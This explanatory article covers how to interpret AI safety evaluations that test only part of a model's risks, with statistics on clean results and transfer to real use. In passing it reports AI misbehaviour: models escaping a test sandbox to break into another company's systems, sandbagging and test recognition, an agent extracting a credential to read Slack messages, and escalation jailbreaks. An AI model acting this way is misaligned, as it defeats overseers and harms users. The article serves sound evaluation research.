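# How to read safety evaluations that cover only part of an AI model's risks

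## What a partial safety evaluation is

A safety evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of whether an AI model could cause serious harm. Testers might ask the model for help with a weapon, let it act freely on a practice computer network, or give it an opportunity to break its instructions, and then score what it does. AI companies run these evaluations before they release a new model and publish many of the results in a report called a system card.

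An ordinary benchmark is a standard set of tasks that produces a score. According to *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, benchmark designers often start from what is easy to measure, while safety evaluators start from a threat model, which is a concrete account of how things could go wrong, and work backwards to a test. An evaluation is partial when it covers some of the ways a model could do serious harm and leaves out others. All real evaluations are partial in this sense, because there are a great many possible threat models and testers cover only some of them.

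### The risk space

The risk space is every combination of harm, actor, model configuration and setting in which a model could cause serious harm. A risk area is a named part of that space, such as help with biological weapons or unauthorised actions by an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks with little supervision).

The actor, which in some threat models is the AI itself, matters about as much as the kind of harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats money, skill, equipment and access as rungs on a ladder, some of which each actor already has. A model can add rungs, and the danger depends on how many were missing. The same model can therefore pose quite different risks when used by a novice, an expert, a well-equipped organisation or a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out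 how the company manages catastrophic risks, accordingly has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns known kinds of weapon and people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other concerns novel weapons and a well-funded team that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

Configuration means which version of the model is used and what runs alongside it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers. A tester may test the model with all of these protections on or all of them off. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove the protections.

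A model's risks also depend on where it is used. A coding agent with internet access can act on the world in many more ways than a model in a chat window. Anthropic's policy gives special attention to models used inside AI companies, because a model there might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge whether it is safe.

Two more dimensions apply to all of these. One is elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do or is inclined to do, by prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is, and simple omissions can cause it. In an October 2024 statement that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, or taking several answers and keeping the best. The company thought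 the risk that this had caused a substantial underestimate was low, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

The remaining dimension is the stage of development, since risk can begin before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes protections for three stages: research, deployment inside the company, and deployment to the public. In July 2026, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the following month, tied that incident to a need for stronger safeguards at every stage of training.

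Suppose a developer draws up a modest list of 10 kinds of harm, 5 kinds of actor, 4 configurations and 6 settings. That makes 10 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 1,200 combinations, or 10,800 with three strengths of elicitation and three stages of development. Each combination could need its own test, and good tests take a lot of work. Grey and Segerie mention one evaluation of AI research skills in which the human comparison group spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks, not counting the time spent designing them.

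The figure of 1,200 exaggerates the problem. Many of the combinations could not occur in practice, since a lone novice could not run a uranium enrichment plant whatever the configuration. Many others are similar enough that testing one gives some evidence about the next. A sensible evaluator therefore never aims to fill in the whole grid. But the grid also leaves out risks that come from combined abilities. Grey and Segerie stress that abilities which look manageable one at a time can be dangerous together. For example, a model that can both recognise a test and deceive could behave well only while someone is checking, and testing the two abilities separately would not reveal this.

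An evaluation's coverage is how much of the risk space it tests, and which parts. The choice of parts deserves as much attention as the amount, because fifty tests of the same easy case cover less than five tests of different hard ones. The untested remainder is everything in the risk space that no evaluation has tested.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Tests also differ in whether they measure the model's abilities, its inclinations or the protections around it. A favourable result is evidence that the risk is acceptable, and what counts as favourable depends on which of these the test measures.

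A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push it hard. If the model still fails, the favourable reading is that it lacks the ability, in which case it hardly matters who is asking or how good the safeguards are. This is the most reassuring kind of result for a developer, but its reliability depends on how hard the testers pushed. Grey and Segerie point out that an evaluation can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot definitively prove that it lacks one.

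A model's ability to produce dangerous output also doesn't show that people can use it to cause harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes tests of a model's output from tests of what people manage to do with it. The latter include uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. The results can differ greatly depending on the task. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed the multi-stage laboratory work. A report that mentioned only one of these studies would give a one-sided picture of the risk.

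A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Grey and Segerie give the example of a system that can write malicious code on request but does not do so unprompted. A favourable result means that the model behaved acceptably in the situations the testers set up, although it may have been able to misbehave. How well that result predicts later behaviour depends heavily on how closely those situations resemble the ones the model will encounter.

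A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold under attack. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe an automated system the company built to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past those protections. The company compared the system's findings with those of outsiders it had offered rewards for breaking its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It wanted an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined, and in October it declared the goal met. Such comparisons are needed because a favourable safeguard result shows only that the attackers in the test did not get through with the skill and time they had, and better attackers might.

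In that case the attackers stand for human misusers. Grey and Segerie's third category, which they call control, covers only tests where the adversary is the AI itself, trying to subvert the measures that contain it. "Safeguard test" here covers both kinds of adversary, though success against one does not imply success against the other. For example, a filter that stops a clever human questioner may do nothing about a model that hides a flaw in the code it writes.

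For some years developers relied mostly on capability results. Transformer's January 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the standard argument as safety through incompetence, meaning that a model is safe to release because it cannot do dangerous things. Researchers quoted in the article expected this argument to fail soon, and in cybersecurity it has. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For cybersecurity risks, the case for releasing such a model has to rest on its propensities and safeguards.

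In practice, developers combine the three. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines a claim about capability (the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities) with claims about propensity (severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely) and safeguards (catastrophic harm would probably meet some mitigation). It also includes a claim about coverage, that the threat modelling is sufficient. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, because evidence about the listed threats does not help much if the list is missing the threat that matters.

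### What "partial" can hide

A statement that a developer "evaluated the model for cyber risk" can conceal at least three different gaps, and they call for different repairs.

The most obvious gap in a safety evaluation is a risk area that nobody tested. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. The policy names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now the company's evaluations cover only AI research. It reasons that AI research probably suits the models' current strengths, that it is easier to assess, and that a speed-up there could quickly bring on the other dangers. These are decent reasons, but a favourable result on AI research still leaves weapons development untested, and a reader who saw only the heading might assume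 otherwise. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, likewise listed areas for which the company was still developing threat models and evaluations, including nuclear and radiological risks and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The company also moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

An evaluation can also be partial because testers ran too few trials in an area they did examine. If a model does something terrible once in many thousands of conversations, a few hundred test prompts will probably miss it, and the result will look the same as for a model that never does it.

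An evaluation can also be partial because the testers ran plenty of trials under conditions unlike real use. Some of this is unavoidable. CSET notes that safety tests measure proxies, since testers won't carry out a biological attack to see whether the model helps. CSIS adds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harmful answers depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as on the model, so changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

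Kaur also says that, to support a claim about real use, an evaluation needs enough trials to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent those in real use, and a result that generalises beyond the particular test items. The first requirement is about small samples, and the other two are about artificial conditions. All three apply only to tests that were run, so an evaluation can meet them in every area it covers and still leave most of the model's risks untested.

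### Who tests, and what happens to the result

Developers test their own models. Outside organisations, known as third-party evaluators, also test some of them, often in a short window before release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to have METR, a non-profit evaluator, assess its models and safety practices. Governments also run evaluations through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which has measured the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can complete on their own.

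Evaluation results usually affect release decisions through a published risk threshold, which describes a dangerous level of ability and the protections that a model at that level requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities, and defines two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments of Astra, it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more testing, it concluded on September 1 that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. The process worked roughly as designed because cybersecurity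 had a threshold and a set of tests.

Thresholds are less mechanical than they look, though. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In it, Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's thresholds may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework.

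A company can declare a threshold met without a test result that meets it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, but noted that the assessment was uncertain. As Zinner says, both can be true. Acting on a forecast at least lets a developer respond before an evaluation confirms the danger. But it takes judgement about how the danger will develop, and nothing prompts anyone to make that judgement in an area with neither a threshold nor a test.

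### A model with five risk areas

A hypothetical AI model has five risk areas, A to E. Evaluators have tested A and B, but nobody has tested C, D or E. Someone must now decide whether to release the model.

For example, A could be help with biological weapons, B cyberattacks, C nuclear and radiological weapons, D mass persuasion and E unauthorised actions by an agent. Each area has its own range of actors, configurations and settings, so the evaluators have sampled only part of even A and B, perhaps with few trials or in an artificial set-up. The developer in this example knows that C, D and E exist, but in practice the untested risks also include harms that nobody has thought of. The decision is hard even without those harms, because how far the results in A and B bear on C, D and E depends on what the five areas have in common, and testing only A and B cannot settle that.

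## What a clean test result shows about the tested area

Suppose that in area A of the example, help with biological weapons, the evaluators ran several hundred trials and the model never gave dangerous help. This is a clean result, meaning one with no failures. A failure is a trial in which the model does the harmful thing the testers are looking for. Readers need to know how much this result shows about A before they can ask what it implies about C, D and E.

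Enough clean trials can show that a model rarely fails under a particular procedure, and that is often worth knowing. But as Grey and Segerie pointed out, no test can definitively prove that a model lacks an ability. So the common slogan that evaluations can show danger but never its absence is true only if "absence" means that the model lacks the ability.

### Hidden abilities and failure rates

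*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. When a model fails a task, testers can't tell whether it lacked the ability or whether they failed to bring it out, because they have no principled way to know when they have elicited everything the model can do.

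Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests, among other things, whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work), and the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. They also worry that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it is missing from the material in front of it as it works.

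Kaur seems to reach the opposite conclusion. She thinks calling safety benchmarks worthless is an overcorrection, and she calculates when a clean result is strong evidence of safety.

The arithmetic and the examples both hold up because the two papers address different claims. Barnett and Thiergart ask what a model could do under any elicitation, including techniques nobody has invented yet. Kaur mostly asks how often a model fails under one fixed procedure, with given prompts, tools and scoring. Testers can estimate that rate by sampling, just as a factory can estimate its share of faulty bulbs. GPT-4 Turbo's 5% was a reasonable measure of how the model did under the original procedure, but a very poor guide to what it could do with better tools.

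Kaur agrees with Barnett and Thiergart about hidden abilities. She says a clean result on a benchmark, however many prompts it contains, is almost no evidence about whether any elicitation could make a model produce a rare harmful output.

### What a particular attacker could achieve

For misuse, the claim that matters usually lies between these two and concerns whether the people who would misuse the model could get dangerous help from it. Barnett and Thiergart concede that only the capabilities humans can elicit matter here. Evaluations could then work in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Evaluators can gain an edge by testing a version without safety training, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the dangerous task. They lose that edge if someone steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that evaluations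 at the time of writing missed important threats or elicited too little of the models' capabilities.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is more hopeful. A red team, a group of testers who play the attackers, can stand in for the real ones if it has at least as much labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try the same thing, and its members are probably more skilled. If such a team fails, the terrorists will probably fail too.

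This argument only works while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. As elicitation methods improve, the developer has to repeat the test, which is feasible if the model stays on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, attackers can use every improvement that outsiders discover later, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can build a red team that substitutes for the whole machine-learning research community. The comparison is also much weaker when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a state may have more expertise than the evaluators, who can't easily find out how much more because the information is classified.

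Comparing the labour of two groups of people doesn't help if the model itself may be deliberately underperforming. Redwood suggests fine-tuning the model on dangerous tasks, so that training penalises poor performance. But this works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks. Suppose a developer uses five of ten dangerous tasks for training and the other five for testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion, and collusion is one of the test tasks, training may never remove the problem. Barnett and Thiergart add that people can't write training examples for abilities that exceed their own.

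A claim about what an attacker could achieve can be reasonable, but it depends on assumptions about skill, security and training that trials cannot establish, however many are run.

### An upper bound from zero failures

The failure rate under a fixed procedure is much easier to deal with. Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one trial, and assume for now that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)^n.

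AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model fails on 1% of such prompts, the chance that it gets through all 520 without a failure is 0.99^520, or about 0.5%. A clean result would therefore make a 1% failure rate hard to believe. To find an upper bound with 95% confidence, look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

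p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

If a test finds 0 failures in 520 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were higher, the testers would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, giving 0.58% here.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. It isn't the probability that this model's failure rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

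Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on the harm and on how many people use the model. At a rate just below the bound, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 failures. That might be tolerable for rude replies but is clearly intolerable for working pathogen recipes.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

A rate of 0.1% and a rate of 0.05% both lie well below this bound. To see whether a clean result favours one over the other, compare how likely each rate made it. Let p_u be the failure rate of an unsafe model, p_s the lower failure rate of an acceptably safe model, and n the number of independent trials. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is unsafe, divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe:

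likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence either way. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth of their prior value.

In Kaur's example, p_u = 0.001, p_s = 0.0005 and n = 520, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. The best possible test result would lower someone's probability that the model is unsafe only from 50% to about 44%.

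This comparison assumes that the safe model is only twice as good as the unsafe one. Even if the safe model never fails (p_s = 0), the ratio is still 0.59, because an unsafe model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no failures on 520 prompts 59% of the time.

The same benchmark gives much stronger evidence when failures are more frequent. If the unsafe model fails 1% of the time and the safe one 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model is the unsafe one would fall to about 7%. Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to move the odds by a given amount, assuming that the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. The number grows sharply as failures become rarer.

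| Change in the odds that the model is unsafe | Unsafe model fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A failure rate one-tenth as high requires about ten times as many trials. How much the test needs to lower the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the starting odds and on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one.

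Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on how many testers could run. With that many, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model is unsafe if an unsafe model's failure rate would be below about 0.0014%. She doesn't claim that help with biological weapons is this rare, since nobody has good measurements of the rate. If a harm is that rare, she advises developers to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

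Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by also counting borderline answers as failures, which raises the failure rate. But the result is then about borderline answers, and someone has to show that they are a good guide to the catastrophic ones.

### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of a clean result on each of seven suites. If it fails 0.1% of the time, its chance is above 5% on all eight, and it is 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. At that failure rate, a suite would need about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%.

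A test suite large enough to show that a model fails less than 1% of the time can still be far too small to show that it gives fewer harmful answers than the last model, which developers often report. Suppose the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%. Kaur found that none of the eight suites would have even an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and that AdvBench would have a 23% chance. Reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

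These findings come from a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and a reader can check most of it with a calculator. The failure rates are less well supported, because Kaur assumed them from published estimates and applied the same rates to all eight suites instead of measuring them for each one.

The suites don't all measure harmful answers, either. The 250 prompts she counts from XSTest are safe requests, used to check whether a model refuses too much. SafetyBench, with 2,100 items, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a perfect score would be little evidence of whether the model will write malicious code. These figures support the conclusion that suites of this size can't rule out rare failures, but they can't be used to rank the suites.

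### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The calculations so far assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from a few templates, so 25 prompts might be the same request in slightly different words. If the model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others, so the later refusals add less information than the first.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information. If each group contains m related prompts and the correlation between results within a group is ρ, the formula is:

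effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as roughly 153. Using 153 in the earlier formula raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is an approximation and recommends modelling the groups directly. A beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate, gives a bound of about 1.2% for the same figures. The two methods give corrections of different sizes, but both show that the simple bound was too low.

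Repeated answers to one prompt create a similar problem. In a 2023 model card, Anthropic reported testing Claude 2 on 328 prompts and finding four on which it gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't include the number that were harmful. The rate per response would have been more useful, because users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate it from the published numbers.

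The count can be even further off when a skilled tester adapts each message to the model's last reply. An expert might send a hundred messages this way. Kaur counts them as a single trial because they are steps in one attempt, so a report that counted every message would overstate the number of trials a hundredfold. A second trial would mean starting again with a different tester or a different random seed, and with nothing carried over.

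### Would the testers have found the fault?

A single adaptive campaign can provide far more evidence than a benchmark of 520 prompts if the testers are good at telling unsafe models from safe ones.

The detection rate is the probability that the evaluation finds a fault that is present. The false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a fault in a model that is acceptably safe. If the detection rate is 0.9 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1, an unsafe model gets a clean result with probability 0.1 and a safe model with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is 0.1/0.9, so it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value.

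Kaur measures such changes in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. A factor of nine is 3.17 bits, about as much as a clean result on 4,400 benchmark prompts when the unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.05%. But if the false-alarm rate is 0.85, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the clean campaign provides only 0.58 bits. The testers are still just as good at breaking unsafe models, but they also break most safe ones, so a model that survives has mainly been lucky. Five independent campaigns at that false-alarm rate would together provide less evidence than the single campaign that gave 3.17 bits. These rates are Kaur's illustrations and don't describe any real team.

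To estimate the detection rate, testers need a positive control, a model they know has the fault. They might train a model to help with a dangerous task under certain conditions, then ask a red team that doesn't know the conditions to find the fault. If the team succeeds in 18 of 20 independent campaigns, the estimated detection rate is 0.9, but with only 20 campaigns the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.68 to 0.99.

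A clean result is very hard to interpret without a positive control, which is a test on a model known to have the fault. Even if testers never raise false alarms, the result's value depends on how often they catch the fault when it is present. If they catch it 90% of the time, a clean result cuts the odds that the model has the fault to a tenth of what they were, but if they catch it 5% of the time, those odds hardly change. The published result looks the same in both cases. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models suitable for use as positive controls but almost never report how often their testers catch the fault.

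A positive control can also mislead, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by accident, and a model that recognises tests may be harder to catch than the control was. The false-alarm rate is even harder to estimate, because that requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. When testers can't estimate it, they can use a cautious upper limit, which gives the clean result less weight.

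Two more mathematical papers lead to similar conclusions. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the highest level of danger that any test detects as an estimate of the true level. In its model, the estimate can't be too high, and it falls further short as the tests become less sensitive. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) studies audits in which the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results. It proves that passing such an audit can certify a model as robust if the budget is large enough and the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. If the auditor is weak, the result shows only that the model passed that particular audit.

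### One attempt or many

A low failure rate on single attempts may offer little reassurance if an agent can keep trying. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts can matter by reanalysing a published test of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra.

In that test, Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided a long task into four milestones. They started each model from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone and had it try ten times without guidance. It failed every time. If the success rate is the same at all four milestones, applying the zero-failure formula to the 40 failed attempts gives a rate of at most 8.8% per milestone, at 97.5% confidence.

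Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then asked how many attempts an agent could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%. The answer depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the agent has to go back to the beginning every time, it needs four successes in a row, and the test supports the 1% limit for at least 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, it only needs four successes in total, and the limit holds for just 10 attempts. (Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt.)

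The same 40 failures therefore support very different claims about a patient agent, depending on whether it can save its work. Real agents often can, for example by writing files or leaving a program running.

Even the figure of 10 assumes that the prepared states don't make the task look harder than it is in practice, that there is no other route to the goal, that the agent doesn't improve as it goes, and that attempts don't share a hidden cause of success. Suppose that in one campaign out of ten an agent finds an approach that solves every step, and that otherwise it solves none. Testers who try two milestones separately will measure a 10% success rate on each and may infer a 1% chance of completing both, when the true chance is 10%.

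### Testing a claim of absence

Researchers often begin a statistical test by assuming there is no effect, then look for strong evidence against that assumption. This is risky when the effect is a danger, because a small or careless study will usually find no strong evidence, even if the danger is real.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. The evaluator first chooses a threshold, such as a 1% rate of success at a dangerous task, then uses a one-sided test to determine whether there is enough evidence to conclude that the model's true rate is below it. If there isn't, the evaluator can't claim that the capability is absent at that rate.

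To show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials with no successes. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would still succeed at least once in 299 trials about 26% of the time, and so fail the test. If the evaluator instead plans 473 trials and allows one success, the same model passes about 92% of the time. More trials can therefore help developers without weakening the protection against unsafe models.

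Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also describe a sequential test, in which the evaluator checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough to conclude that the capability is present or absent. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average. The calculation has to account for the stopping rule, because an evaluator who keeps checking an ordinary significance test and stops when it gives the result they want will eventually get that result, even if it is false.

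Zhou and colleagues' method lets the tester choose cases and stop at will. It treats testing as a series of bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't make money on average, and a tester who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so reaching $20 at any point is good evidence against the hypothesis. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But it looks for groups of inputs, above a chosen minimum size, on which the model performs poorly on average. Twenty observations won't establish whether a model causes a disaster once in 100,000 uses.

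Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their tests to published evaluation data. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability were underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the policy claims attached to them.

Uplift studies have the same problem. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise existing studies for small samples and missing control groups. They want researchers to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement in performance, and to recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. If the result is not significant, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond limits set in advance. The 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier found no significant effect, but a reader can't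 tell from that alone how large an effect the trial could have missed.

If evaluators test 20 capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and accept a 5% error rate on each, they have a 64% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent, assuming the tests are independent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore provide corrections that demand stronger evidence for each capability. The simplest one raises the number of clean trials needed per capability from 299 to 597. Vaccaro and colleagues warn against strict corrections, but in the studies they have in mind, researchers start by assuming that the AI gives no uplift, so a strict correction makes real danger harder to report. Both recommendations therefore make evaluators less likely to miss a danger.

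### What a report needs to state

A sentence such as "we observed no harmful outputs" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the result. Kaur proposes a reporting template in which the developer names the harm and the threat model, describes the elicitation procedure, and says whether a trial is a prompt, a response or a whole campaign. The developer also gives the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, and an estimate of how closely related the trials are. A reader can use this information to work out an upper bound on the failure rate.

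To judge how much the result should change their minds, readers also need the detection rate, the positive control used to measure it, and an estimate or upper limit for the false-alarm rate. Kaur recommends that developers decide what size of effect they want to detect before running the test, and state the claim they think the result supports. If they suspect that the harm is too rare for any benchmark they could practically run, they should say so and name the other evidence they are relying on. If a laboratory is worried about a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and gets a clean result on AdvBench, it should report only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 174.

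Most of this requires no new experiments, since developers already know how many trials they ran. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harm for which a developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on one another. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the review does not show whether the system cards of 2026 are better.

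## Whether a test result carries over to real use

A developer could report every number that Kaur asks for and still know little about how the model will behave once people are using it. The numbers describe the test. To reach a conclusion about use, the developer needs an argument, which for area A of the example runs roughly like this:

1. In the test, the model almost never gave dangerous help with biological weapons.
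2. The test inputs resemble what real users will send.
3. The testers tried as hard to get dangerous help as real users will.
4. The model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.
5. The version in the test is the version people will use.
6. So the model will almost never give dangerous help in real use.

Trials can establish only the first line. Lines 2 to 5 are linking assumptions, which connect behaviour in a test to behaviour in use. Kaur gives a short proof that a developer can't do without them. Suppose all of a model's harmful answers come from one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test and almost all of the real traffic. A clean result is then compatible with harm on nearly every real request, however many trials the testers run.

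None of the four assumptions is ever exactly true, so a reader needs to know how inaccurate each one is and whether the error makes the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Test inputs and real inputs

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. She measured similarity in two ways, one based on the words in each text and the other on a neural network's representation of its meaning. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries. The word-based scores were 0.18 and 0.057, and the meaning-based scores were 0.19 and 0.055.

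Much of this gap is unsurprising, since a set of harmful requests should differ from everyday questions. Kaur also notes that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic, so a benchmark could be far from everyday use and still close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and she knows of none that is publicly available. For biological weapons, attackers are the users who matter most, so her comparison doesn't settle the assumption about inputs. It is better evidence against the broader claim that a good benchmark score shows how a model treats its ordinary users.

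Test results are most likely to carry over to real use when the tests are built from real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that the company's staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each generate a new one, while another model simulated the responses of their tools. An automated monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, flagged Astra on 34 tasks (0.063%) and Sol on 73 (0.135%).

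The simulation revealed failures that a benchmark designer might not think of. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages. But OpenAI's engineers aren't typical users, and the company treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside OpenAI. Past traffic also shows only what people asked earlier models to do, and they will probably give a more capable model different work.

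### Long conversations and refusals

A test that uses realistic requests can still be unrealistic if it stops after one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 13, 2026) argues that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Its main criticisms include those of single-prompt tests and refusal rates. Anthropic uses "safety eval" to mean a test of whether a model responds well to a given input, and excludes tests of specific capabilities.

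According to passages quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, people tend to extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may handle the first message well and fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user builds up a romance scam while claiming to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they suggest the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and react to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it responds inappropriately at any point in the conversation.

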